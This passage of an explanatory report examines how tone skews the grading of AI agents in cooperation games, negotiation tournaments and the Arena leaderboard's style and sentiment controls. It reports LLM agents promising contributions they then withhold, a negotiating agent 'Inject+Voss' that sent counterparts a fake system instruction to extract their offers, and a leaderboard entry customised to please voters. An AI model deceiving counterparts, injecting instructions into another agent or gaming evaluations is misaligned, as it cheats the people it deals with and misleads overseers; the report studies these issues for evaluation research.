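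The researchers didn't rate the tone of the messages, so the results can't show whether the agents that withheld information were polite about it. The results do show why a grader shouldn't judge an agent only by what it writes, since the same agent can politely ask for help and fail to answer another agent's request in the same round.

### Betrayal in Diplomacy

Researchers linked language to betrayal among people before they studied the link in language models. In the board game *Diplomacy*, players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them all at once. Nothing forces them to keep their agreements. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae et al., 2015) compared alliances that lasted with alliances that ended when one player attacked the other. Sudden changes in the balance between the two players' politeness, positive sentiment or talk about future plans tended to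 come before a betrayal.

Tone was evidence in those games, but a grader could easily misuse it. The signal was a change over time in how two people wrote to each other, which a grader can't see by scoring a single message. It also doesn't mean that polite players were trustworthy or that blunt ones weren't.

Meta's Cicero, an AI system released in 2022, played *Diplomacy* against people and negotiated with them in English. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen games between Cicero and human players. Cicero consistently outplayed the people but was worse at deception and persuasion, and the researchers attribute its success to strategy rather than communication. Cicero is now mainly of historical interest, and its limitations are weak evidence about what current models can do. But its record is a reason not to judge how well an agent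 communicates by how often it wins.

### When a broken promise isn't a lie

An agent's move can differ from its message for innocent reasons, such as a change in the situation after it wrote the message. In the exchange where a Claude agent proposed OptionB and then chose OptionA, its opponent had proposed OptionA at the same time. Each agent read the other's proposal before moving, then chose what the other had suggested. They may have been trying to accommodate each other, though the first agent looks like a cheat if only the moves are considered.

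This excuse is less plausible for Qwen. In their published prompt, Seyedin and colleagues ask for the public message and the contribution in a single reply. If the games ran that way, an agent couldn't learn anything new between making a promise and breaking it.

Some promises also have conditions. In one private message, Qwen offered to contribute 10 tokens "if you do the same". If the other agent gives nothing, keeping the tokens doesn't break that promise. A program that searches messages for numbers could easily record it as an unconditional promise of 10.

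An agent may also misunderstand the game. The two Claude agents that agreed to "cooperate with OptionA" kept their word, but they wrongly thought OptionA was the cooperative choice. In another trial, after both players had cooperated, a Claude agent apologised and suggested OptionA as a way to reduce both penalties, when it would have raised them. In the experiment with compensation, Claude apologised 13 times after it had cooperated, and mutual defection followed each time.

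Ufeoshi and colleagues gave the agents the full table of penalties, but an agent may still misread it. A researcher could check by asking the agent, before it moves, what penalty each player would get for each combination of choices. Swapping the names of the two options in half of the games would also help, because an agent that picks "OptionA" because of its name would then cooperate in one half and defect in the other.

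Incompetence can also look like greed. In the fishing simulation, groups of four cooperative Mistral-7B agents used up the resource in one round on average. An observer who saw only the harvests might conclude that all four were exploiting one another.

The behaviour is still harmful, whatever its cause. If an agent defects because it misread the table, its opponent takes the same 10 penalty points as if the agent had lied. The cause matters to a developer fixing the problem or a grader judging honesty, but not to whether the agent's behaviour was cooperative.

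### What a grader can count

Three simple measures cover most of what these experiments can tell a grader:

- The *promise-keeping rate* is the number of promises an agent kept divided by the number it made.
- The *cooperation rate* is the number of cooperative moves divided by all moves.
- The *stated–actual gap* is the average amount promised minus the average amount given, over the rounds in which the agent made a promise.

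No single measure of cooperativeness is enough. Suppose three agents each play the public-goods game the same way in every round. The table counts a promise as broken if the agent falls short by more than 5 tokens or 25% of the promised amount, the margins Seyedin and colleagues use. Each token an agent contributes gives the other four players a total of 1.28 tokens.

| Agent | Promises | Gives | Promise-keeping rate | Cooperation rate | Gap | Gain to the others per round |
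|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing | 0 | Undefined | 0% | Undefined | 0 |
| Modest | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 6.4 |
| Ambitious | 20 | 14 | 0% | 100% | 6 | 17.9 |

The ambitious agent has the worst record of keeping promises but contributes the most to the group. The modest agent always keeps its promises but is not very generous. Their cooperation rates are the same because any contribution above zero counts as cooperation. Similarly, Claude's cooperation rate was 100% with or without public messages, although its average contribution doubled from 10 tokens to 20 when it could send them. When moves vary in amount, a grader should also report the average amount.

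The silent agent makes no promises, so it can't break any. An agent could also earn a perfect record by making one easy promise and keeping it, so a grader should report the number of promises alongside the rate. The grader should also record whether an agent gave more or less than it promised, not just the size of the gap. If an agent promises 10 tokens and gives 16, its statement was inaccurate, but nobody would complain of being cheated.

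For choices without amounts, such as those in the prisoner's dilemma, it helps to check whether the agent chose the option it named and whether that option was cooperative. The agents that agreed on OptionA kept their word, but the option was not cooperative. An agent that proposes OptionB and then defects does not keep its word. The opponent's choice should be judged separately. In 22 trials, Gemini apologised for defecting, offered no compensation, and then cooperated every time, but its opponent defected in 18 of them. A grader who counted only mutual cooperation would blame Gemini for those 18 defections.

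Deciding what counts as a promise is the hardest part, and tone can influence that decision. Seyedin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify statements that didn't contain a number and assign each an expected contribution. In their example, "I believe in cooperation" might count as a promise of about 17.5 tokens. If it did, an agent that wrote this and gave 10 would count as deceptive, while one that gave 10 without saying anything friendly would not. The measure would then penalize warm language, which is the opposite of the mistake a careless grader might make.

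The safest approach is to count only specific commitments as promises, not vague expressions of goodwill. A researcher who controls the game can also ask each agent to enter its intended move in a separate field that the other players can see, so that the tone of the agent's message doesn't change what it has promised.

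## When tone changes the outcome of a negotiation

The tone of an offer can affect what each side gets from a negotiation, because it can lead the other party to accept the offer, reveal what it needs or walk away. In the sale described earlier, the two sides together lose 40 units if the buyer takes offence at a curt message and leaves. If a word of thanks would have kept the buyer talking, a grader can fairly give the thanks some credit.

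If the score measures how well a message is likely to work, a courteous offer may deserve more points than a blunt one at the same price, but we can't tell without evidence of how courtesy affects outcomes.

### Prices, trades and impressions

*Distributive bargaining* divides a fixed amount. When two people haggle over a used chair, every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer. *Integrative bargaining* covers several issues that the two sides value differently, so they can increase the total value by trading concessions. If a tenant cares most about the moving date and the landlord about the length of the lease, each can give way on the other point, and both do better than if they had met halfway on both.

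*Counterpart subjective value* is how the other side felt about the negotiation, usually measured with a questionnaire about its fairness, the relationship, and their satisfaction with the result and the process. It can matter commercially, since a supplier who felt cheated may not come back.

### A tournament of 451 agents

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a tournament that measured all of these. They had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for negotiating agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each exercise, every agent met every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across both rounds.

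GPT-4.5 read each set of instructions and scored it from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and showing empathy) and for dominance (being forceful and advocating for one's own interests). An agent can score high on both. The researchers then estimated how each quality was related to the results:

outcome = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × warmth + *β*₂ × dominance + error

Here *β*₁ is the difference in outcome associated with one more point of warmth at the same level of dominance. In the price negotiations, the main outcome was how far the agreed price beat the agent's best alternative, such as selling the chair to a used furniture shop. An agent that reached no deal gained nothing. In the contract negotiations, agents earned up to 3,500 points for a deal and 500 if they reached no deal.

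Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, warmer agents did better on nearly every measure. They gained more on price, earned more points on contracts, created more value jointly with their counterparts and left better impressions. More dominant agents also gained more on price, but dominance had no significant effect on outcomes other than the value an agent claimed for itself.

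In negotiations that ended in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points per contract and no longer created significantly more value. More dominant agents earned more points per contract and got better prices. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents succeed by avoiding impasses, since they get no better terms when they do reach a deal.

MIT Sloan's press release about the version published in *PNAS*, *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), describes two of the agents. The instructions for "The Art of the Deal" called for "ruthless tactics", and other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to gain much. "Therapist 2.0" had orders to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal", so its warmth was evidently not a sign of generosity. It did well on reaching deals, its own gain, joint gain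 and the impressions it made.

### Why warm agents look worse when only deals count

Warm and cold agents reached deals with different counterparts, so the results don't establish that warmth costs an agent money in each deal but makes up for it by leading to more deals, although that may be true.

Suppose two agents each negotiate with the same 100 counterparts. Fifty are eager and will settle on terms worth 30 units to the agent. The other fifty are reluctant and will settle only on terms worth 10. Both agents ask for the same terms, but one is curt and offends the reluctant counterparts, who leave.

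| | Curt agent | Courteous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with eager counterparts | 50, worth 30 each | 50, worth 30 each |
| Deals with reluctant counterparts | None | 50, worth 10 each |
| Average gain per deal | 30 | 20 |
| Average gain per negotiation | 15 | 20 |

The courteous agent never accepts worse terms from any counterpart, but its average deal is worth a third less, only because it makes additional deals with reluctant counterparts. Comparing only completed deals introduces *selection bias*, because tone helps determine which negotiations end in a deal and so makes the groups being compared different.

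The same bias can make dominant agents look more successful than they are, because their hardest negotiations may end without a deal, leaving the profitable ones to be counted. It can't fully explain their better prices, though, because they also gained more when the researchers counted every impasse as zero.

"Value creation" in this tournament seems to have depended mostly on whether the agents reached a deal at all. In the researchers' summary figures for the rental negotiation, the average deal rate was 63% and the average value created was 3,807 points. An impasse gave the two sides a combined 1,000 points, so the average deal must have created about 5,460. The agents' deal rates ranged from 39% to 87%. If every deal had created exactly 5,460 points, the agents with the lowest and highest rates would have averaged about 2,740 and 4,880. The actual lowest and highest averages were 2,708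 and 4,891, and the figures for the employment negotiation match just as closely.

Measures that exist for every negotiation are a better test of whether warm agents give more away. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), which compares cooperative, neutral and headstrong agents, notes that agreed prices exist only for deals, so it also records each side's opening offer, its concessions and the final gap between buyer and seller in every run. If a courteous seller has dropped its price further than a curt one by the fourth message, later walkouts can't explain the difference. This comparison still has to account for conversations that end before the fourth message.

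### What the warmth score measured

Vaccaro and colleagues scored the agents' instructions, which can affect the substance of a negotiation as well as its tone. The examples of dominant instructions they gave GPT-4.5 covered how to set anchors (opening offers meant to pull the final price towards them) and how to answer counteroffers to the agent's own benefit. A seller that opens at 98 instead of 85 may get a better price however politely it asks.

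The examples of warm instructions included how to improve counterpart subjective value, which an agent can do, for example, by thanking the other side or by giving them a better deal. This example also makes one of the findings partly circular, because instructions to leave a good impression could count as warm, and the finding was that warm agents left good impressions.

One of the researchers independently scored a fifth of the instructions and agreed well with GPT-4.5 (intraclass correlations of 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that a person and a model can apply the definitions similarly, but it doesn't separate tone from concessions, because the definitions mix the two. People also chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written them more carefully.

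The researchers found in the transcripts that warmer agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, and that all three were associated with reaching deals. But agents have more to be grateful for once they've agreed, so a deal can cause gratitude, as when a negotiation ends with "Wonderful, thank you, we have a deal". Counting only the gratitude in the first few messages would reduce this problem.

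The impressions also came from AI agents. To check them, Vaccaro and colleagues used 228 ratings that human negotiators had given in another experiment. An AI agent read each transcript and answered the same questionnaire from that negotiator's point of view. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.576, so the AI ratings account for about a third of the variation in the human ones. The researchers take this as a sign that their findings extend to people.

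A correlation between people's and models' ratings can't show that either set is free of tone bias. If both rate a polite counterpart as fairer than the terms justify, that shared error raises the correlation. Both may also give higher ratings to negotiations that ended in a deal, which would produce a correlation even if they disagreed completely about tone. Liking a polite negotiator is a legitimate part of subjective value, so the ratings are useful for predicting whether a counterpart will be pleased, but they are poor evidence of whether the terms were fair.

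### Tough wording with the same opening offer

Experiments with people isolate the effect of wording better, and they found that warmth was a disadvantage. In *Communicating with Warmth in Distributive Negotiations Is Surprisingly Counterproductive*, Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2019) compared a "warm and friendly" style with a "tough and firm" one while keeping the first offer the same. They trained a language-processing algorithm to measure the differences between the styles, which were mainly in length and politeness.

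In a field experiment, Jeong and colleagues posed as buyers of iPhones on Craigslist. Tough messages got larger discounts than warm ones, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022). In the laboratory, pairs of participants bargained over an antique sugar bowl, and warm buyers paid about 15% more on average than tough buyers. The researchers tracked the concessions and attributed the difference to sellers making better counteroffers when an offer used tough language. Sellers didn't report enjoying the tough negotiations any less.

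One likely reason is that sellers took politeness as a sign that the buyer would pay more. In another part of the research, outside raters saw the tough buyers as more dominant. If sellers did read politeness this way, tone worked by changing what they believed about the buyer's limit, much as a seller who asks "Could we say 95?" suggests that they might take less. The warm and tough messages also differed in length, so politeness may not be the only cause.

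The last experiment is the most relevant to anyone who uses human graders. In a poster on the same research, Jeong, Minson and colleagues (2017) describe showing 103 people three warm and three tough messages from the sugar-bowl negotiations. The participants rated how likely each message was to produce a sale, a substantial discount and a future sale, and how much the recipient would enjoy it. They expected the warm messages to be better liked and to get better economic results. They were judging messages as a grader would, and they got the effect of warmth on price backwards. A grader who defends a high mark for courtesy on the grounds that it works may be repeating a common belief that is wrong for this kind of bargaining.

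Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, has been accused of data fraud in other work. Her three co-authors all state on Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators record where their data came from, that she took no part in collecting data for any of the four studies. In November 2023, one of them, Michael Yeomans, announced a full independent audit of the paper.

In one experiment, warmth changed the price but not the counterpart's feelings, while the reverse happened when people bargained with software. In *The Effect of Virtual Agent Warmth on Human-Agent Negotiation* (2019), participants negotiated with two versions of the same agent that differed in warmth. They were more satisfied with the warm version and more willing to negotiate with it again, but the researchers found no difference in the gains, the number of agreements or the rounds needed.

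Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, review further mixed results. Kopelman and colleagues found that deliberate displays of positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions. Barry and Friedman found that agreeable people did worse in distributive bargaining but not in integrative bargaining. Sinaceur and Tiedens found that anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. These findings can be consistent, since a seller with no other offers may give in to an angry buyer while a seller with three can leave. But they do show that a fixed bonus for courtesy can't be used to estimate what courtesy achieves.

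### Prompts that change the offers too

Vaccaro and Curhan propose to settle such questions by setting the warmth and dominance of AI agents directly and running thousands of negotiations at each combination. This would fix one weakness of the tournament, because the researchers would assign the warmth instead of leaving it to whoever wrote the instructions, but other things could still change along with the tone.

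*Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) shows that personality instructions can greatly change how much a language model concedes. The researchers gave models different personalities and had them negotiate a refund. Agents told to be agreeable gradually gave up over 40% of their initial claim, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. If agreeable agents reach more deals, the obvious reason is that they conceded more.

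*Deal Me Maybe* (2026) gave AI buyers and sellers emotions. Angry buyers drew larger concessions from sellers but rarely reached a deal, while happy buyers reached the most deals and got the smallest concessions. This resembles the pattern for dominance and warmth in the tournament. But the angry language itself may not have caused the larger concessions. The economic constraints were the same in every condition, but the agents chose their own offers and decided when to stop. An angry buyer may have refused more offers, so that sellers had to keep cutting the price until one side gave up.

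None of these experiments with language models varied tone while holding the offers fixed. A researcher could do so by having ordinary software choose every offer and decide when to accept or quit, following the same rule in each condition. The language model would only put each decision into words, courteously in half the negotiations and bluntly in the other half. Li and colleagues separated content from wording this way in their Werewolf games. The conversations could still develop differently, because the counterpart might answer a courteous offer more generously, but that difference would have started with the wording.

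### Choosing an outcome measure

Each measure of a negotiation's outcome suits a different question, and each can mislead.

| Question | Suitable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent do well for its owner? | Its own gain per negotiation, counting impasses | An average over deals alone hides the walkouts |
| Did the two sides use the chance to trade? | Joint gain, in integrative bargaining | A high average may only reflect a high deal rate |
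| Can the agent reach agreements? | Deal rate | An agent can reach 100% by accepting anything |
| Will the other side want to deal with it again? | Counterpart subjective value | A pleasant tone can make up for poor terms |

A grader who looks only at prices also can't tell whether an agent achieved a high gain through deception. "Inject+Voss", one of the tournament's best agents at claiming value, sent its counterparts a fake system instruction to list their offers from first to final, with an assurance that the agent wouldn't see the answers. It ranked in the bottom 12% for the impressions it left.

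A single deal or walkout is also weak evidence about the messages that preceded it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that their rankings stabilized only after about 200 negotiations per agent. With enough negotiations, the outcomes already include any effect of tone, so adding a separate bonus for courtesy would count that effect twice.

The most direct measure of how cooperative the agent was towards its counterpart is the counterpart's own gain, which is the joint gain minus the agent's. That gain rises when courtesy stops a buyer from leaving a fair deal, but falls by 15 units when courtesy persuades the same buyer to pay 95 instead of 80, even though the seller's owner would be pleased and the buyer might rate the agent highly.

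## Removing tone from preference rankings by regression

A company that runs a public leaderboard has a huge number of votes on answers the models have already written, and it can't turn those answers into matched pairs as an experimenter could. It can still estimate how much tone helped each model and subtract that from the model's rating. The best-known attempt comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena.

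### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models whose names the site hides. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote the answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes that people cast after seeing the names don't count towards the rankings.

Ranking models by the share of battles they win would be unfair to any model that happened to face strong opponents, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critical audit of the site. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, instead uses a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a strength, θ, and sets

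P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two equally strong models each win half of their battles against each other, and a larger gap in strength makes the stronger model more likely to win. Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the gaps between strengths affect the predictions, so the operator has to fix one rating by hand. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, from July 2025, fixes the old model Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 and sets every other rating relative to it.

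### Subtracting the effect of tone

*Style control* adds one more term to the equation:

P(A beats B) = σ(θA − θB + γ·z)

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the estimated effect of that difference on the vote. If z is 1 when A's answer is warm and B's is neutral, a positive γ means voters favour warmth.

Say that A beats B in 60% of the battles in which A is warm and B is neutral, and that γ is 0.25. The model adds up effects in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so we subtract there and convert back:

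log-odds of a 60% win rate = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405

without the effect of tone = 0.405 − 0.25 = 0.155

adjusted win rate = σ(0.155) = 54%

A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The same 0.25 adjustment would lower a 90% win rate by only about 2.5 percentage points, because a model that wins that often has few close votes that tone could change.

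The clearest evidence for a γ of 0.25 would come from other battles between the same two models in which both answers were neutral. If A won 54% of those, its warmth would account for the rest of its lead, provided nothing else differed between the two sets of battles.

### From length to sentiment

Researchers first used this kind of adjustment on language models to control for length. Dubois and colleagues produced a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers. LMSYS, the research group then running Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024, and its *Does style matter?* cites the work of Dubois and colleagues as a precedent.

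The two methods measure length differently. Length-controlled AlpacaEval divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, extra length hardly changes z. LMSYS divides the difference by the combined length of the two answers. A difference of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20.

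LMSYS also counted headers, lists and bold text, which models write in Markdown, a simple formatting language. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be long, so the coefficient for lists also picked up the effect of length. A coefficient for tone can pick up the effect of an omitted feature in the same way.

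In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation as very positive (extremely enthusiastic), positive, neutral (calm and factual), negative, or very negative (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive). The researchers instructed it to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was. They counted emojis separately.

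The table shows how often an answer with the tone in the row beat an answer with the tone in the column.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

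Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Oddly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes. Arena attributes this to users who ask to be insulted, with requests such as "Roast me", and vote for the chatbot that does it. That's plausible, since the insults are the substance of what these users asked for.

Arena also concludes that voters tend to prefer emotional answers, whether positive or negative, to neutral ones. The table doesn't support this for mildly negative answers, which lose to neutral ones almost two to one.

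These percentages aren't adjusted for length or for which model wrote the answer, so they aren't estimates of the effect of tone. The researchers observe that recent models sound more emotional than older ones. If recent models are also better, very positive answers would win more than half of their battles even if voters ignored tone.

The regression does make those allowances, and its coefficients for tone are small:

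| Feature | All features included | Only tone and emojis included |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |
| Emojis | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The coefficient for a very positive tone shrinks by about a third when the regression includes length and formatting. Emojis have little effect with or without these controls, so there is little evidence that they attract votes independently of the cheerful prose around them.

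Tone could still matter despite the coefficient of 0.029. LMSYS normalised its style features so that their coefficients could be compared. If LMArena did the same for tone, each coefficient describes the effect of a typical amount of variation across all battles, so a rare tone could have a small coefficient and still decide many of the battles in which it appears.

When the regression controlled for style, sentiment and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Length had the largest effect, so some of these changes may have been unrelated to cheerfulness.

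### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

The experimental Maverick had already caused a dispute in April 2025, when users questioned its leaderboard result. LMArena responded that Meta should have been more open about having customised this version to suit people's preferences, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 8 April 2025).

LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles for the public to inspect. It also promised to change its policies and to test the version of Maverick that Meta had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. LMArena didn't explain in its statement how the model had been customised, though the researchers who developed sentiment control later cited it as an example of strong stylistic and emotional appeal.

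Singh and colleagues then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 models on the site in one month before releasing Llama 4. They argued that testing many versions and publishing only the best score inflates that score. Several of them worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge this. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that every developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in.

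Eleven extra points would let a model beat an equal in only about 52% of battles. But new votes remove only the part of a high score that was due to luck. If a developer tests 27 versions and the friendliest one wins because voters like friendliness, it will keep winning as new votes come in. LMArena wrote that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements", which is true only if a more likeable tone counts as an improvement.

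An example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the software behind the leaderboard, fits the plain Bradley–Terry model to a set of votes released in July 2025. The experimental version of Maverick still ranks in the top ten there, with 1,067 points to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1,061, although their confidence intervals overlap.

Style control can lower such a model's rank, but the main problem was that the model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. Style control couldn't have solved that problem, which needed a rule about what developers may list.

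### When votes can't separate strength from tone

Now suppose that A is warm in every answer and B is neutral in every answer. A still wins 60% of their battles, but there are no longer any battles in which both are neutral. The votes tell us only that

θA − θB + γ = 0.405

Perhaps tone has no effect and A is stronger by the full 0.405. Perhaps γ is 0.25 and A is slightly stronger. Or perhaps γ is 0.405 and the two models are equally good. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting another million wouldn't show which is right. Statisticians say that the data don't *identify* γ.

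Adding more models doesn't help either if each of them always uses the same tone. Write t for a model's tone, so that z = tA − tB. Then

θA − θB + γ(tA − tB) = (θA + γtA) − (θB + γtB)

The votes determine only how the sum θ + γt differs from model to model. An analyst could raise γ and lower the strength θ of every warm model to compensate, without changing any predicted win rate. The software may still print a precise-looking answer, because many regression programs default to small coefficients when several solutions fit equally well.

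The regression can estimate γ because real models vary their tone. If A is always warm, the regression has to estimate γ from other models and assume that A's warmth wins votes at the same rate as theirs. That assumption could easily be wrong, since people may like one model's enthusiasm but find another's grating.

A better remedy is to have the same model answer a random subset of prompts warmly and the rest neutrally. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

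### When good answers are also warm answers

A model's tone also tends to depend on the situation. A chatbot may be cheerful when it can do what the user asked and subdued when it has to refuse. Even if voters cared only about getting an answer, its cheerful replies would win more often, and the regression would attribute the extra wins to cheerfulness. Style control would then lower the score of whichever model was cheerful most often, which might be the one that helped most often.

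LMSYS and LMArena both admit this weakness in their posts about style control. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation, which makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. LMArena warns that positive sentiment may correlate with answer quality in ways the regression doesn't capture.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard where this may have happened with waiting time. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, used the same kind of regression with length, Markdown and loading time as its style features. Voters preferred slower answers. The report suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful work, but says an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

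One possible explanation is that the slow answers really were better. Some models in the comparison could reason at length before replying, which takes time. When Scale AI compared Claude models with and without this extended thinking, the thinking versions did better on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th. If thinking both improves and delays an answer, subtracting the effect of the delay removes some of the credit for the thinking. The final ranking, which controlled for all three features, put the model 3rd.

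### When warmth is part of the job

Even a perfect estimate of γ can lead to a worse ranking, because voters sometimes reward tone for good reasons. A user who asks for help with a condolence letter needs a warm one. Subtracting the advantage of warmth there removes real merit, an error statisticians call *over-control*.

Suppose half of all prompts ask for condolences, where warmth is worth 0.5 in log-odds, and the other half ask for computer code, where it's worth nothing. A regression with a single γ will estimate the value of warmth at about 0.25. A model that is warm only in condolences then loses half the credit it earned for warmth. A model that is warm only about code earned no credit for warmth but still loses 0.25, so it ranks below an equally good model that just supplies the code.

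Estimating γ separately for each kind of task would stop the penalty on the chatty coder. But it would make the rankings of condolence letters worse, because the regression would correctly estimate an effect of 0.5 and remove all of it. Someone would still have to decide whether voters should like warmth in a condolence letter, since the regression measures only how much they do.

Some evidence suggests that the effects of style vary by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently when models searched the web than in ordinary chat. It made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default for search while it investigated the difference.

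### What the tone classifier measures

All of this assumes that z measures tone. Two of the examples LMArena published to illustrate its five classes suggest that the label can also reflect content.

In the example of negative tone, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot tells the user that there was no need to mention that Sally is a girl, and concludes that she has seven sisters, when the right answer is one. A voter might well reject this answer because it is wrong, but the regression doesn't measure correctness, so it could attribute the loss to the negative tone.

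In the example of a very negative tone, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot replies that this never happened, that moving a country is impossible and that the question is nonsense. The reply is curt but correct, and it should rank above a politer one that invents a date. Answers like this could be another reason very negative replies beat neutral ones, alongside the requests for a roast.

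Random mistakes in the labels would also shrink the estimate, as in the work of Pryzant and colleagues. If these mistakes cut γ from 0.25 to 0.15, the adjusted win rate in the 60% example would be 56% instead of 54%, and the rest of the tone advantage would still appear as strength in the ranking.

The five classes also miss much of tone. The message "80. That is an even split." and a formal, very polite offer of the same price would probably both count as neutral. The classes don't cover assertiveness or hedging either, so a leaderboard that controlled for sentiment could still reward models for sounding more confident than they should.

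### What Arena controls for now

In April 2025, LMArena said it would soon add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard. It doesn't appear to have done so. The votes it released that July came with counts of tokens and Markdown elements for style control, but no sentiment labels. Arena's changelog from July 2025 to October 2026 has no entry for adding sentiment or emoji controls.

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for search, which implies that the style-controlled ranking was the default for ordinary chat.

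In May 2026, Arena added two more features to the regression used for all four rankings, each to correct for a voting bias. It had begun turning some ordinary one-model chats into battles, and found that voters in those battles favoured both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

The default text ranking therefore most likely adjusts for length, Markdown and these two biases, but not for sentiment. A model that wins votes by being cheerful keeps that advantage in the ranking, except where its cheerfulness also makes its answers longer or more heavily formatted.

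Arena relies less on votes when ranking agents. Its Agent Arena ranking, launched in June 2026, uses behaviour during a session, such as whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. Tone could still affect some of these signals, since people may be slower to complain to a friendly agent.

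## Scoring procedures that grade content apart from tone

Regression adjusts scores after grading, but a developer who commissions the grading can instead change what graders read and what they report. The options range from adding one line to the instructions to ignoring the wording altogether, and any of them can remove useful information along with the tone. Most tests so far concern citations, formatting or exam answers, so their results apply to negotiation messages only by analogy.

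### Telling the grader to ignore tone

In the simplest procedure, the developer only adds a warning to the grader's instructions, such as "Judge the offer, and don't reward politeness or confidence." In another version, the grader reaches a verdict, looks for signs that tone influenced it, and then decides again.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested both versions on pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. They used 500 pairs to test whether positive wording misled the judge. In another 500, a language model had worded the incorrect answer assertively and the correct one hesitantly. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer.

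| Judge and type of wording | Ordinary instructions | With a warning | With self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, positive | 86.4% | 90.8% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, positive | 86.2% | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B, positive | 78.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, assertive | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, assertive | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B, assertive | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |

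Self-critique helped every time and the warning helped in four of six cases, though no gain exceeded 4.4 points. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes, but this can't be checked from the table because it has no figures for the same answers in plain wording.

The assertiveness test also cannot detect overcorrection. The incorrect answer was always the assertive one, so a judge that always distrusted assertive answers would get every pair right. Including pairs in which the correct answer is assertive would reveal this bias.

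Self-critique corrected fewer errors than the warning on pairs where the wrong answer cited invented authorities. Claude Opus 4.6 initially got 106 of these pairs wrong; the warning fixed 62 and self-critique fixed 28. The judge often identified the citation as fake but still described its verdict as unbiased, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students denied that liking the instructor had affected their ratings.

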